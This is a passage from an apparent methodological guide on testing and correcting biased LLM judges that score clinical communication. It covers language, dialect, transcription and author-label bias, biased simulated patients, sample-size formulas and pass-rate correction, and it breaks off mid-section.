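A larger crossed study shows why a significant result from one judge is not enough. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models answer questions from simulated mental health patients. Three judges then marked whether each answer recommended, for example, seeing a clinician. Agreement between the judges was low, with an average kappa of 0.118. On the same answers, one judge's marks showed that patients who gave few details received this recommendation more often than patients who gave many. Another judge's marks showed the reverse, and both results were statistically significant. The judges' marks showed no significant differences by gender or race.

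An evaluator with enough crossed scores can estimate these effects together. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a family of methods, called differential rater functioning, that test whether a judge is harsher or more lenient towards a particular group than expected from its general severity.

### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

The 11-criteria study that Rouillard and colleagues cite appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians. It used questions from community health workers and answers from five models and local clinicians, all collected for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

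Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every criterion, then discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. The last column below shows how the judge's average distance from the clinicians changed from English to Kinyarwanda. Positive numbers mean a worse match in Kinyarwanda.

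| Judge | Equivalent criteria, of 11 | Overall tendency in English | Change in distance in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to the clinicians | +0.05, harsher |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | +0.24, more lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much too harsh | +0.12, harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much too lenient | +0.10, more lenient (uncertain) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | −0.13, harsher |

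GPT-OSS's scores were closer to the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English. The model was too lenient in English and scored more harshly in Kinyarwanda, which narrowed the gap but did not necessarily make it a better judge of Kinyarwanda.

The best jury's scores were equivalent to the clinicians' on five criteria, one more than Claude's alone. This jury gave Claude, Gemini and MedGemma different weights. The researchers chose those weights to match the clinicians' scores on these same answers, so the advantage over Claude might not extend to new answers. A jury that weighted all five judges equally was equivalent on only one criterion. The gap between this jury's scores and the clinicians' hardly changed in Kinyarwanda, because shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

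The judges agreed with one another more than with the clinicians. The average weighted kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Agreement among judges would therefore have been a misleading measure of their accuracy.

The judges did worst on demographic bias. The criterion asked how far an answer avoided bias based on features such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. Nearly every judge gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, although the clinicians marked some of them down. The criterion may be hard to apply to a single answer, since unequal treatment often shows only when answers for different patients are compared. The clinicians knew the local setting and could compare six answers to each question, but those answers were all for the same patient. A rubric item on demographic bias is therefore a poor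 replacement for a description swap.

These results come from judges from 2025, whose prompt contained the rubric and four scored examples but no Rwandan guidelines. Williams and colleagues think a more detailed prompt might narrow the gap. The language comparison is also imperfect, because the English and Kinyarwanda ratings covered different questions and some of the text was machine-translated.

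### The same content in different languages

A cleaner language test uses the same content in every language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges general questions and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Average scores from four open judges differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Two further judges showed the same pattern, with a range of about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and up to 1.3 for Qwen3 32B.

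Text in languages that are less common on the web tended to receive higher scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models give higher scores when they are less certain what good text looks like. Uncertainty was associated with higher scores, but language still had an effect after they accounted for uncertainty. In the Rwandan study, three judges gave harsher scores in Kinyarwanda and two gave more lenient ones. A hospital cannot assume the direction of the error, so it needs to measure the error for each judge and language.

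Checking only whether a judge picks the better of two replies will miss this problem. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which developers use to score replies when training other models. These models often picked the better reply in more than 90% of pairs. Yet with a single pass mark for all languages, pass rates differed between them by up to 43 percentage points.

Comparing clinicians with a model is safer within one language. If the judge adds half a point to every Hindi reply, clinicians and the model gain equally on Hindi messages. But if the model answers most of the Hindi messages and clinicians answer most of the English ones, the model's overall average rises more. Reporting results separately by language prevents this distortion.

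### Dialect and non-native writing

It is hard to find studies that directly test how dialect or non-native English affects the scoring of clinical conversations. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of models that score second-language learners, found no study that compared dialect groups. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. The models rated the tweets on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. They rated the African-American Vernacular English versions more negatively, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. Naming the dialects widened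 it further. Tweets are very different from clinical messages, but the result is a reason to prefer direct rating over side-by-side comparison when the writers being compared use different dialects.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences for text in African American Language than for text in mainstream English. Because reward models help train other models, this bias could spread to the models that hospitals use to score clinical communication.

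Judges can give non-native writing lower scores for warmth as well as for language. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), all six judges gave text by non-native writers lower ratings, including for competence and warmth, without being told who wrote it. Native Japanese raters also marked the text down, so comparing the judges' ratings with theirs would not reveal the whole bias.

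Medical students may face a similar penalty. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, describes four studies in which automated scoring placed non-native English speakers 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations too low. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student would fall to about the 31st percentile with a 0.5 penalty and the 12th with a 1.2 penalty. An evaluator can reduce this penalty by scoring grammar separately and telling the judge to ignore it when scoring empathy. The evaluator can test whether the instruction works by correcting only the grammar in a few replies and scoring them again.

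The way a patient writes can also change a model's reply. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), models usually wrote explanations at college level for questions in Standard American English, and at twelfth-grade level or below for the same questions in African American English. Simpler text could help a patient if it contains the same information. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models became less accurate when patients described an illness in their own voice. Patients write portal messages in that voice, so tests on tidy clinical summaries may overstate how well a model serves some patients.

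### Accents and transcription errors

When a judge scores a spoken visit, errors can enter before it reads anything. Researchers measure transcription quality with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) compared transcripts of Black and White patients talking with nurses in home healthcare. One Amazon transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

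A transcription error in the patient's words can lower the clinician's score. Suppose a patient says "I'm scared it's cancer" and the software omits "scared". The clinician's reply, "I can see why that frightens you", then responds to a fear that the transcript doesn't show, and a judge may give it less credit. The software can also miss small signs of listening. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that software failed on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues in conversation.

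*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) comes closest to measuring how machine transcription affects a judge's communication scores. It used conversations in African-accented English, some of them medical, and had models summarize both human and machine transcripts. A judge scored the summaries from machine transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average than those from human transcripts. Because the judge scored summaries rather than the speakers' communication, scores for empathy or clarity may not drop by the same amount.

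To measure how transcription errors affect scores, a hospital can have a person correct the machine transcripts of some visits from each patient group, then have the judge score both versions. If the corrections raise scores more for one group, transcription errors are causing part of that group's score gap.

### When the simulated patients are biased

An evaluator can vary a simulated patient's description at will, but the model playing the patient may change much more about the patient than the evaluator did. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, September 2026) reports on a medRxiv preprint that tested this. The preprint's researchers simulated 4,320 conversations about HIV prevention medicine, using 216 combinations of six demographic factors. Anal sex appeared in 100% of the cases written for gay men, 83% for bisexual men and 3% for heterosexual men.

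Such stereotyped cases can distort a student's score, even if the judge makes no mistakes, by hiding the student's failure to ask every patient about a risk factor. In an examination with 100 gay and 100 heterosexual male patients, for example, a student might ask only the gay men about anal sex. At the rates in the preprint, 103 patients have this risk factor and the student finds 100 of them, or 97%. If 30 of the heterosexual men had it rather than 3, the student would find 100 of 130, or 77%.

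The preprint also examined the written cases separately from the live role-play. The model gave female characters higher alcohol use in the written cases but played them as drinking less, and the two errors cancelled out in the finished conversations. An evaluator who checked only those conversations would have missed both. It is safer to assign the clinical facts independently of the patient's identity, write them into the case, and then check that the role-play matches them. The preprint covers one clinical scenario, so the exact rates may not apply to others.

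Newer models do not necessarily write more representative patients. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* describes a study in which models overrepresented Black people among patients with conditions such as sarcoidosis and lupus. The median misrepresentation was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for the older GPT-4.

Some groups may be missing altogether. Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models for 250 British patients each and found no very young or older people among them. An evaluation built on those patients could not detect poor communication with an 85-year-old. Specifying the groups in advance solves that problem, but a model can still caricature them. *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication* offers a framework for simulating patients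 who speak African American Vernacular English. Speakers of the dialect should review such material before anyone uses it to test a judge.

Human actors can also score groups differently. In a randomized British study, *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments*, simulated patients scored medical students whose performances were scripted to merit the same grade. For failing performances, they gave the Black student a median of one mark out of eight less than the White student. For borderline performances, they gave the Black and Chinese students one mark more than the White student. Human ratings used as a reference for a judge should therefore be checked for group differences.

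### How many cases a subgroup check needs

Many subgroup checks are too small to find the differences they look for. For two separate groups of replies, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / *d*²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group, and *d* is the smallest gap worth detecting. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *d*.

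Affective empathy scores in *The Biased Oracle* had a standard deviation of about 0.5. To detect a gap of 0.2 points, an evaluator would need 98 replies per group (2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.04). Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many.

The same formula gives the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect. With 78 speeches per gender, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.22 points, and with 52 per region, about 0.27 points. The human check, with 10 speeches per group, could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.63 points or more. The review of second-language scoring found a median of 34 people per group, enough to detect a gap of about 0.34 points if scores varied as much as in this study. A null result from any of these does not rule out smaller biases.

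A description swap needs far fewer cases because each reply serves as its own comparison. The formula no longer includes the factor of 2, and SD becomes the standard deviation of the change in score between the two versions. If that were 0.3, detecting an average change of 0.2 would take about 18 replies. A small pilot can estimate this standard deviation. Scoring some unchanged replies twice also shows how much the scores vary by chance.

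Repeated runs do not count as extra cases. An evaluator who tests 20 messages with five names each and runs the judge three times has 300 scores but still only 20 messages. Using several names per group does help prevent one unusual name from skewing the result. Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely, and ten independent comparisons with no real differences have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The evaluator should therefore choose the main comparisons in advance and publish any null result with the smallest gap the check could reliably detect.

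## Testing a judge before relying on it

Before relying on a judge, a hospital has to test it on the hospital's own material. The hospital collects human ratings for a sample of replies, compares the judge's scores with them, and then makes small edits to the replies to see which edits change the scores.

Some evaluations skip the human ratings. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a language-model judge scored three OpenAI models on 14 scripted scenarios about psychological safety, and no human expert scored any of the replies. The researchers acknowledge that judges can respond to apologetic phrasing. Without human ratings for comparison, they could not tell whether a higher score reflected a better reply or more apologies.

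### Collecting reference ratings

The raters should suit the criterion. Clinicians can rate appropriateness, and people without medical training can mark jargon. Empathy is harder to rate because even experts often disagree about parts of it, so ratings from both clinicians and patients are useful. Raters should not score replies they wrote.

It helps to have every source answer the same patient messages, so that difficult questions affect all of them equally. The sample also needs a separate group of replies that clinicians edited from a model's draft. These may resemble neither clinicians' own replies nor unedited drafts, so testing a judge on only those two kinds would not show how it scores edited ones. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, healthcare professionals gave about 85% of the edited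 drafts at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 43% of the physicians' own texts and 42% of the unedited drafts.

The sample also needs poor replies, including borderline ones. A random sample may contain few, so the evaluator can look for more among replies that drew complaints or needed a second explanation. Clinicians can write some too, but invented failures tend to be easier to spot than real ones.

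How many people should rate each reply depends on how well they agree. If *r* is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The formula assumes the raters make independent errors. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (Cook, Overgaard and colleagues, 2025), three physicians rated simulated consultations. The reliability of a single rating was 0.34 for how humanlike the patient seemed, and 0.15 for whether the feedback to the clinician correctly identified strengths and weaknesses. The table applies the formula to those two figures. It also gives the highest correlation to expect between a perfect judge and such ratings, which is the square root of the ratings' reliability.

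| Raters per reply | Humanlike: reliability | Humanlike: highest correlation | Feedback: reliability | Feedback: highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

With one rater per reply, even a very good judge could show a correlation of only 0.5. Three raters per reply is a sensible minimum for tone. An item as unreliable as the feedback item probably needs a clearer definition before it needs more raters.

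Raters should not know who wrote each reply. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed 1,454 people a reply to a real patient's question and told them, truly or falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. The table gives their average empathy ratings out of 5.

| Actual author | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
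| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

When both replies carried the same label, the chatbot led by about one point. When the labels were accurate, it led by 0.72 points, so ratings from people who know the source would be the wrong standard for testing a judge. The size of the label effect is less certain than its direction. The study included only people who recalled the stated author, and about twice as many remained in the "physician" groups as in the "chatbot" groups, which may have made the groups less comparable.

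The same study is also a good model for blind rating. Eleven research assistants coded the replies for features such as validation and reassurance, with five or six coders per reply. Their training never mentioned chatbots, and they agreed very well with one another.

Removing the label does not always hide the source. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists correctly identified the sources of both answers to a question in about 45% to 60% of cases, compared with 16% by chance. Clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed no better than chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Belief may have raised those ratings, or the clinicians may have assumed that good advice came from an expert. An evaluator can ask raters to guess the source after they finish scoring, then check whether the gap in scores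 between sources depends on those guesses.

The raters should not see the judge's scores before giving their own. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who see a model's verdict first tend to conform to it, even when it is plainly wrong. Ratings collected that way would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### Comparing the judge with the raters

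Suppose clinicians pass 90 of 100 replies, the judge also passes 90, and their verdicts match on 84. The agreement rate is 84%, but the judge has passed 8 of the 10 replies that the clinicians failed.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians pass | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Clinicians fail | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two raters who each pass 90% of replies at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The judge's sensitivity is 91%, but its specificity is only 20%, because it passed eight of the ten replies that the clinicians failed.

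With ten failing replies, that 20% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 51%. Adding poor replies narrows the interval and makes the weakness obvious. If half the sample deserved to fail and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, agreement would drop from 84% to 56%. Because agreement depends so heavily on the mix of good and poor replies, the evaluator has to report that mix.

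If a judge's kappa with clinicians is 0.11, that figure should be compared with the clinicians' kappa with each other. If two clinicians reach 0.60 on the same replies, the judge is inadequate, but if they reach only 0.15, the criterion is too vague for anyone to apply, and replacing the judge will not help. For a like-for-like comparison, the judge's kappa should be calculated with each clinician separately and averaged, then compared with the average kappa between clinicians.

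For scores on a scale, the evaluator also needs the average error for each source, which is the judge's score minus the reference rating, averaged over that source's replies. An overall average can hide a serious bias. Suppose a judge scores model replies 0.4 points too high, and clinicians' replies and edited drafts each 0.2 points too low. If the three groups are equal in size, the judge's overall average error is zero.

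These averages need confidence intervals too. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and each source has 50 replies, the margin on the difference between two sources' average errors is

1.96 × 0.8 × √(2 / 50) = 0.31

Such a test could easily miss a bias of 0.2 points. With 200 replies per source, the margin would be 0.16.

### Controlled edits

Comparing the judge with raters shows how large its errors are, but not what causes them. Controlled edits can identify a cause because each one changes only one feature of the reply. The examples below use the nodule replies.

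| Edit | What a sound judge does | How to check that nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add two stock sentences ("I'm so sorry you're going through this. We are here for you.") to a reply that already acknowledges the worry | Raises no score | The sentences contain no fact, advice or specific offer; a second version adds neutral sentences of the same length |
| Pad the reply by restating what it says | Raises no score, and may lower clarity | A clinician lists the facts and instructions in both versions, and the lists match |
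| Change "not cancer" to "benign" | Lowers the score for plain language only | A clinician confirms that the meaning is the same |
| Replace "Call me if you cough up blood or lose weight" with "Call me if you need to change the appointment" | Lowers appropriateness only | Clinicians confirm that the patient needed the warning; length and tone stay similar |
| Change "Written by a clinician" to "Written by an AI system" | Changes no score | A program confirms that the two replies are identical |

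The fourth edit replaces the warning instead of deleting it, because deleting it would also shorten the reply and remove an offer of help. A judge might then lower the score for those changes rather than for the missing warning.

Two stock sentences of sympathy may deserve some credit when added to a reply that otherwise offers none. Human raters can establish how much by scoring the reply with and without them, with different people seeing each version so that nobody notices the edit. The addition should change the judge's score by about as much as it changes the human scores.

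Edits that seem harmless also need checking. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested models' triage advice on cases rewritten with a different patient gender or tone. The clinicians' majority verdict changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite, perhaps because the clinical meaning had shifted or because the cases were close. The researchers then kept only the cases with an unchanged verdict, but GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage measure still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the case had an uncertain tone. An evaluator can apply the same filter to any edit that should leave quality unchanged. When an edit removes a needed warning, clinicians should instead confirm that the reply got worse.

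### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator adds the two stock sentences to 50 replies that already acknowledge the patient's worry. The judge scores the original and edited versions separately for empathy, from 1 to 5. These invented results show how the score changed.

| Change after the edit | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4 |
| 0 | 24 |
| +1 | 20 |
| +2 | 2 |

The mean shift is (−4 + 0 + 20 + 4) / 50, or 0.40 points. The standard deviation of the 50 changes is 0.70, so the standard error is 0.70 / √50, or 0.099. For 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is

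0.40 ± 2.01 × 0.099 = 0.20 to 0.60

The added sentences are raising the judge's scores. If neutral sentences of the same length leave the scores unchanged, the increase comes from the wording of the added sentences rather than their length.

The effect on a comparison depends on how often each source uses such sentences. If they appear in 90% of the model's replies and 30% of the clinicians', and are equally redundant in both, they add about 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.24 points, to the model's lead.

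Even a mean shift near zero with a narrow interval does not prove that the judge is sound, because large shifts in opposite directions may cancel out. The evaluator should therefore look at the individual changes and, if there are enough pairs, report the shift separately for each source.

### Published tests with changed author labels

The easiest controlled edit is to change the stated author. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 health questions, each answered once by a professional and once by GPT-4o. They labelled the answers "human" or "AI", sometimes falsely, and had eight judges rate their trustworthiness. All eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated answers higher on average when they were labelled "human", and most of the differences were statistically significant.

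Forty people without medical backgrounds showed the same tendency, with average trust ratings of 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. Checking a judge against raters who had seen the labels would therefore have hidden part of the bias. The researchers also used a placebo label, a meaningless tag in the same position, to separate the effect of the label's meaning from the effect of having any label. Because the ratings measured trust, the shift for empathy or clarity could be different.

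In tests on other material, the effects vary by judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten judges to score sets of story ingredients described as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. Compared with scores given without a label, Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mostly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

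The same study shows why an evaluator should first check that a judge uses more than a narrow part of the scale. Two of the ten judges put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. With those two included, the unlabelled scores suggested a self-preference of 0.18 points, but the estimate fell to 0.003 when they were excluded.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) changed only the author's name in a filename. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored the writing quality of four human-written documents many times, from 0 to 10. An AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude, compared with a human name or no name.

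Claude's scores under its own name averaged 0.10 points lower than under rival models' names, but the difference was −0.56 on one document and +0.75 on another, so a label test on a handful of replies could show a bias in either direction. In a second experiment with 90 model-written texts, all three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points.

Some studies found that source labels had little effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), naming a person or a language model as the source changed average agreement with a statement by less than one percentage point. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that models' judgments of logical fallacies were largely stable across author labels, while people's were not. The label may matter less for spotting a fallacy because that task is more constrained than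 rating trust.

The effect of the stated author on people's ratings also varies. In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated relationship advice, and the stated author had no significant effect on any of three kinds of empathy. But *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies with 6,282 participants in which the same AI-written replies seemed more empathic when attributed to humans.

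The wording of the label is also worth varying, since "written by GPT-4" identifies the author as an AI and also names a brand. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, found a similar bias with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

A hospital should remove author labels before scoring, including those in filenames, signatures and notices that AI helped write the message. The label test is still useful for measuring how much a missed label could distort the scores.

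### Published tests of added empathy and damaged advice

A published test that adds only stock sympathy to medical replies is hard to find. The editing experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest, but the models also changed other content. When the researchers put tighter limits on what a model could change, its replies ranked lower on empathy. The limits may have kept out unrelated additions that the judges had rewarded, or left less room for sympathy. Adding the same two sympathetic sentences to every reply would avoid that ambiguity.

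There is more evidence on whether judges notice damaged answers. *DongYuan* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing digestive disorders with Chinese and Western medicine, tested a judge on sound answers and deliberately damaged ones. Average scores were 38.3% lower overall for the damaged answers, and 47.0% lower on a measure of invented content. They were only 29.7% lower on safety, where the damage was subtle errors about treatments a patient should not have. The paper calls the judge strongly sensitive, although the overall drop was below the 40% it had set as the threshold for strong discrimination.

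Results like this depend on the kind of error introduced and the scoring method. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, deleting the most important advice barely changed the score. A judge that detects invented facts may still miss an absent warning, so the test needs a separate edit for each kind of error.

### How easy test material flatters a judge

*PALLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on conversations in palliative care, which supports people with serious illness. Clinical faculty wrote eight scripts, four to demonstrate good communication and four to demonstrate bad. Colleagues then labelled the clinician's turns for five qualities. Each label could only be "good" or "none" in a good script, and "bad" or "none" in a bad one.

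The table gives balanced accuracy on the good scripts. Guessing would score 50%. The better prompting method for GPT-4 included worked examples and took the most consistent answer from several attempts.

| Quality | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, better prompt | Llama 2 13B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 82% | 90% | 70% |
| Empathy | 87% | 94% | 75% |
| Responding to emotion | 70% | 76% | 85% |
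| Presence (active listening) | 74% | 85% | 85% |
| Clarity | 81% | 96% | 88% |

These figures were promising in 2024, but the task left out much of what makes real scoring hard. Ordinary visits mix good and bad turns, but no script did. The rules defined no "bad" label for empathy, so the 94% doesn't measure recognition of cold replies. The test was also small. GPT-4 found 91% of the turns with bad clarity, which is consistent with finding 10 of 11.

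Testing a judge only on easy material can greatly overstate its accuracy. Suppose a judge correctly fails 95% of blatantly poor replies but only 40% of borderline ones. Its specificity is 95% on scripts written to be clearly bad. If four out of five poor replies in the clinic are borderline, its specificity there is 51% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40%).

Llama 2, the smaller model, was trained on 3,000 short exchanges that GPT-4 had both written and labelled, so its scores could reflect GPT-4's standard for how good communication sounds. Clinicians wrote and labelled the test scripts, so the test was less circular than one that relies on a model's labels. But the scripts contained no model-written replies, so the test could not show whether the trained judge scored GPT-4's style higher than a clinician's.

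Wang and colleagues noticed that the models tended to give overly positive labels, especially Llama 2 before training. They describe the work as a feasibility study and call for tests on real conversations.

### When one model does everything

In the study by Cook and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo played the patient in most of the 60 consultations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the rest. Physicians played the clinician in 48, and GPT-4 Turbo played both roles in the other 12. GPT also wrote feedback on the clinician's performance. GPT-4 Turbo and three physicians then rated the conversations and the feedback from 1 to 6.

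| Item | Physicians' average | GPT-4 Turbo's average |
|---|---|---|
| Patient was humanlike | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Dialogue was authentic overall | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Feedback, average of four items | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Feedback correctly identified strengths and weaknesses | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Feedback was specific and actionable | 4.9 | 4.5 |

After adjustment, GPT rated the simulated patient 0.98 points higher for "humanlike" than the physicians did (95% interval 0.71 to 1.24). In about half of their ratings, the physicians noted that the patient was wordy or used odd vocabulary. GPT may have missed these traits because its own writing has them too, and Cook and colleagues suggest that it gave higher scores because it "was rating itself". Only a second, unrelated judge could have shown whether this or general leniency explained the difference.

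GPT's average rating of the feedback nearly matched the physicians', but this was because two errors cancelled out. GPT rated the feedback 0.4 points too high on whether it was correct and 0.4 points too low on whether it was actionable. It also tended to give all the conversations in one run similar scores, at a level that changed from run to run. A judge that scores this way can match the physicians' average without telling good feedback from bad.

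The material again made the test less informative, because GPT had been told to give excellent feedback and mostly did, which left little variation to detect. Cook and colleagues suggest adding deliberately substandard feedback. The physicians also agreed little with one another, so some of the mismatch on individual conversations comes from their ratings. These GPT models are now old, but a current model would need the same separation of roles before its scores could count as evidence.

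### When to repeat the test

A test result applies only to the judge, prompt, set of sources and group of patients tested. The evaluator can keep the rated replies and edited pairs for later tests, provided nobody uses them to improve the judge's prompt, since material used to tune it can no longer provide an independent check.

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The judge's version | The comparison with the existing reference ratings, and all the edits |
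| The prompt or the way the text reaches the judge | The same tests, with new reference ratings if the rubric's meaning has changed |
| A source, including an update to the model that drafts replies | Reference ratings for the new replies, and edits made to those replies |
| The patient population or language | New messages, ratings from people who know that group, and swapped patient descriptions |

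A new version of a judge can reverse a bias. Newer models, for example, penalized padding that an older one had rewarded. The way the text reaches the judge can matter as much. When Popov had Claude Sonnet score one document without an author label, the average was 3.56 through one service and 5.57 through another. Uploading the document as a file on the second service gave 4.77. This test used only one document, so it doesn't establish how common such differences are, but a pass mark set on one system may be wrong on another.

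A company can also update a hosted model without changing the model's name. Where the service allows it, the hospital should request a fixed version and record which one produced each score. It can also rescore the same 50 replies every month. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, this check has about an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of 0.2 points.

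## Correcting biased scores

A hospital that finds a bias in its judge can repair the evaluation or correct the results afterwards. Repair is the better first step, because a statistical correction adjusts only averages and pass rates. It may show that the judge passed too many of a model's replies, but not which ones, so it does not help a student who received a wrong score. It also leaves the rubric unchanged. If an item rewards sympathy whether or not the patient needs it, the corrected score will still reward unneeded sympathy, even if it accurately reflects the rubric.

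### What to repair first

Many of the faults described in earlier sections have a direct remedy. An evaluator can split a vague item into observable ones, judge each pair in both orders, remove author labels, or replace a judge from the writer's model family. An evaluator can also retrain the judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that 93 physician-scored responses from only two cases were enough to improve a small judge of clinical reasoning. Right answers are less definite for tone than for diagnosis, so a judge of communication may need more scored responses.

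The hospital cannot use the same human ratings both to revise the rubric, format or judge and to correct the scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt fits the judge to those replies, which makes its errors look smaller than they are on other replies. The hospital therefore needs a new human-rated sample once the rubric, format and judge are final.

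### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks each reply as empathic or not. It passes most of the replies that deserve to pass, and also some that do not:

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true pass rate gives

judge's pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true pass rate + (1 − specificity)

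and solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

In this invented case, the judge appears to find the model far more empathic than the clinicians.

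| | Model's replies | Clinicians' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Calculation | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.65 |
| Corrected pass rate | 73% | 62% |

Correction shrinks the gap from 25 points to 11. Counting replies confirms the model's corrected figure of about 73%. Of 1,000 model replies, about 727 are truly empathic. The judge passes 691 of these and 109 of the other 273, for a total of 800.

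The same judge overstated the model's pass rate and understated the clinicians'. Lee and colleagues show that whether a judge overstates or understates a pass rate depends on the true rate. At its error rates on the model's text, this judge overstates any true pass rate below 89%, and at its error rates on the clinicians' text, it understates any true pass rate above 43%.

### Why each source needs its own error rates

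Using one sensitivity and one specificity for every source is less expensive than rating a separate sample for each, but it can give misleading corrections. In the invented case, the simple averages are 0.875 for sensitivity and 0.725 for specificity. They give corrected pass rates of about 88% for the model and 46% for the clinicians, which widens the gap to 42 points.

The algebra explains why. When both sources share the same error rates, the term for wrong passes cancels, and

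corrected gap = judge's gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

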